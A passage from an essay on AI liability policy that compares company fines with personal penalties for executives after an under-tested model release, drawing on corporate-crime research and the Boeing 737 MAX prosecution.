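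None of these studies is about AI. Inspectors visit thousands of warehouses and mills, and operators can learn from what happened at other sites. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, and the accidents people fear most haven't happened. The studies are therefore a better guide to whether developers will file reports and run promised tests than to whether they will avoid a disaster. The EU has a clear advantage in getting developers to do this reporting and testing, since its AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, while SB 53 gives nobody a general power to inspect.

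### Fine the company or punish the person?

Shareholders pay a company's fine, and most of them had nothing to do with the release. This is less unfair than it sounds, because they would have profited from skipping the tests, they can spread their money across many companies, and the fine gives them a reason to watch the board, as Pettit had in mind. It is harder to defend at AI developers, where many of the staff own shares. A large fine on Pelham would reduce the savings of the evaluator who had asked for more time. A fine on OpenAI would fall partly on a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, which held about a quarter of the company when it restructured in 2025.

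Fines are also limited in practice by what a company can pay, so no fine can match the damage from a catastrophe, and a developer close to bankruptcy may have little to lose. Prison and professional bans don't depend on the company's ability to pay, and an executive can't treat them as a business expense.

An officer may be able to pass a monetary penalty on to her company. Delaware's corporate law allows a company to reimburse an officer for fines and judgments if she acted in good faith and had no reason to think her conduct was unlawful. If Altman lost in Florida on a finding of ordinary carelessness, OpenAI might pay for him. British rules forbid a financial firm from paying a fine that the regulator imposes on one of its managers. Without a similar rule, the company can end up paying a penalty meant for the individual.

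Personal punishment also tends to fall on the wrong person. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion over the two crashes of its 737 MAX, which killed 346 people. Prosecutors charged only one individual, chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, accusing him of misleading regulators about a flight-control system. He argued that Boeing's engineers hadn't told him about changes to the system and that he was a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in a few hours. He had written embarrassing messages and dealt with the regulator directly, so the records pointed clearly to him. No comparable records pointed to whoever should have made sure he knew what the engineers knew. At Pelham the records point to the evaluator, whose name is on the pass.

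More often, nobody is charged. Brandon Garrett, a law professor, examined 303 cases between 2001 and 2014 in which American prosecutors had settled with a company, and found that prosecutors charged any individual in only about a third. Most of those charged were not top executives. However, managers often lose their jobs when a regulator identifies them as responsible. Karpoff and colleagues followed 2,206 people whom American authorities had named as responsible for false accounts, and 93% had lost their jobs by the time the cases ended.

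Punishing executives personally could also make them too cautious. An executive who faces ruin if a model does harm, but gets only a share of the benefit if it does good, will hold back some models that should be released, perhaps including one that could find weak points in hospital networks before attackers do. Evidence from medicine suggests how large the problem could be. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found in 1996 that when American states limited doctors' liability for malpractice, hospital spending on elderly heart patients fell by 5% to 9% with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Doctors had apparently been ordering treatment to protect themselves. An AI executive might similarly commission unnecessary reports, which would be wasteful but much less harmful than releasing an untested model.

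There is therefore a fairly strong case for relying mainly on penalties for the company, provided that they grow with revenue and somebody checks that the company complies. The company decides how much to spend on safety, it keeps most of the profit from cutting corners, and a regulator can fine it without guessing which employee was at fault. Personal penalties make most sense for the few people with enough authority to change how the company works, and for anyone who knowingly deceives the public or a regulator. The British approach has an advantage over *Park* because it identifies the people with that authority in advance and excuses a manager who took reasonable steps.

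Even so, a regime like that would not have allowed the state to punish any individual in the hardest version of Pelham's story. The chief executive had checked the procedure and had outsiders review it, which is roughly what a regulator means by reasonable steps. The state could have penalized only Pelham itself for that release.
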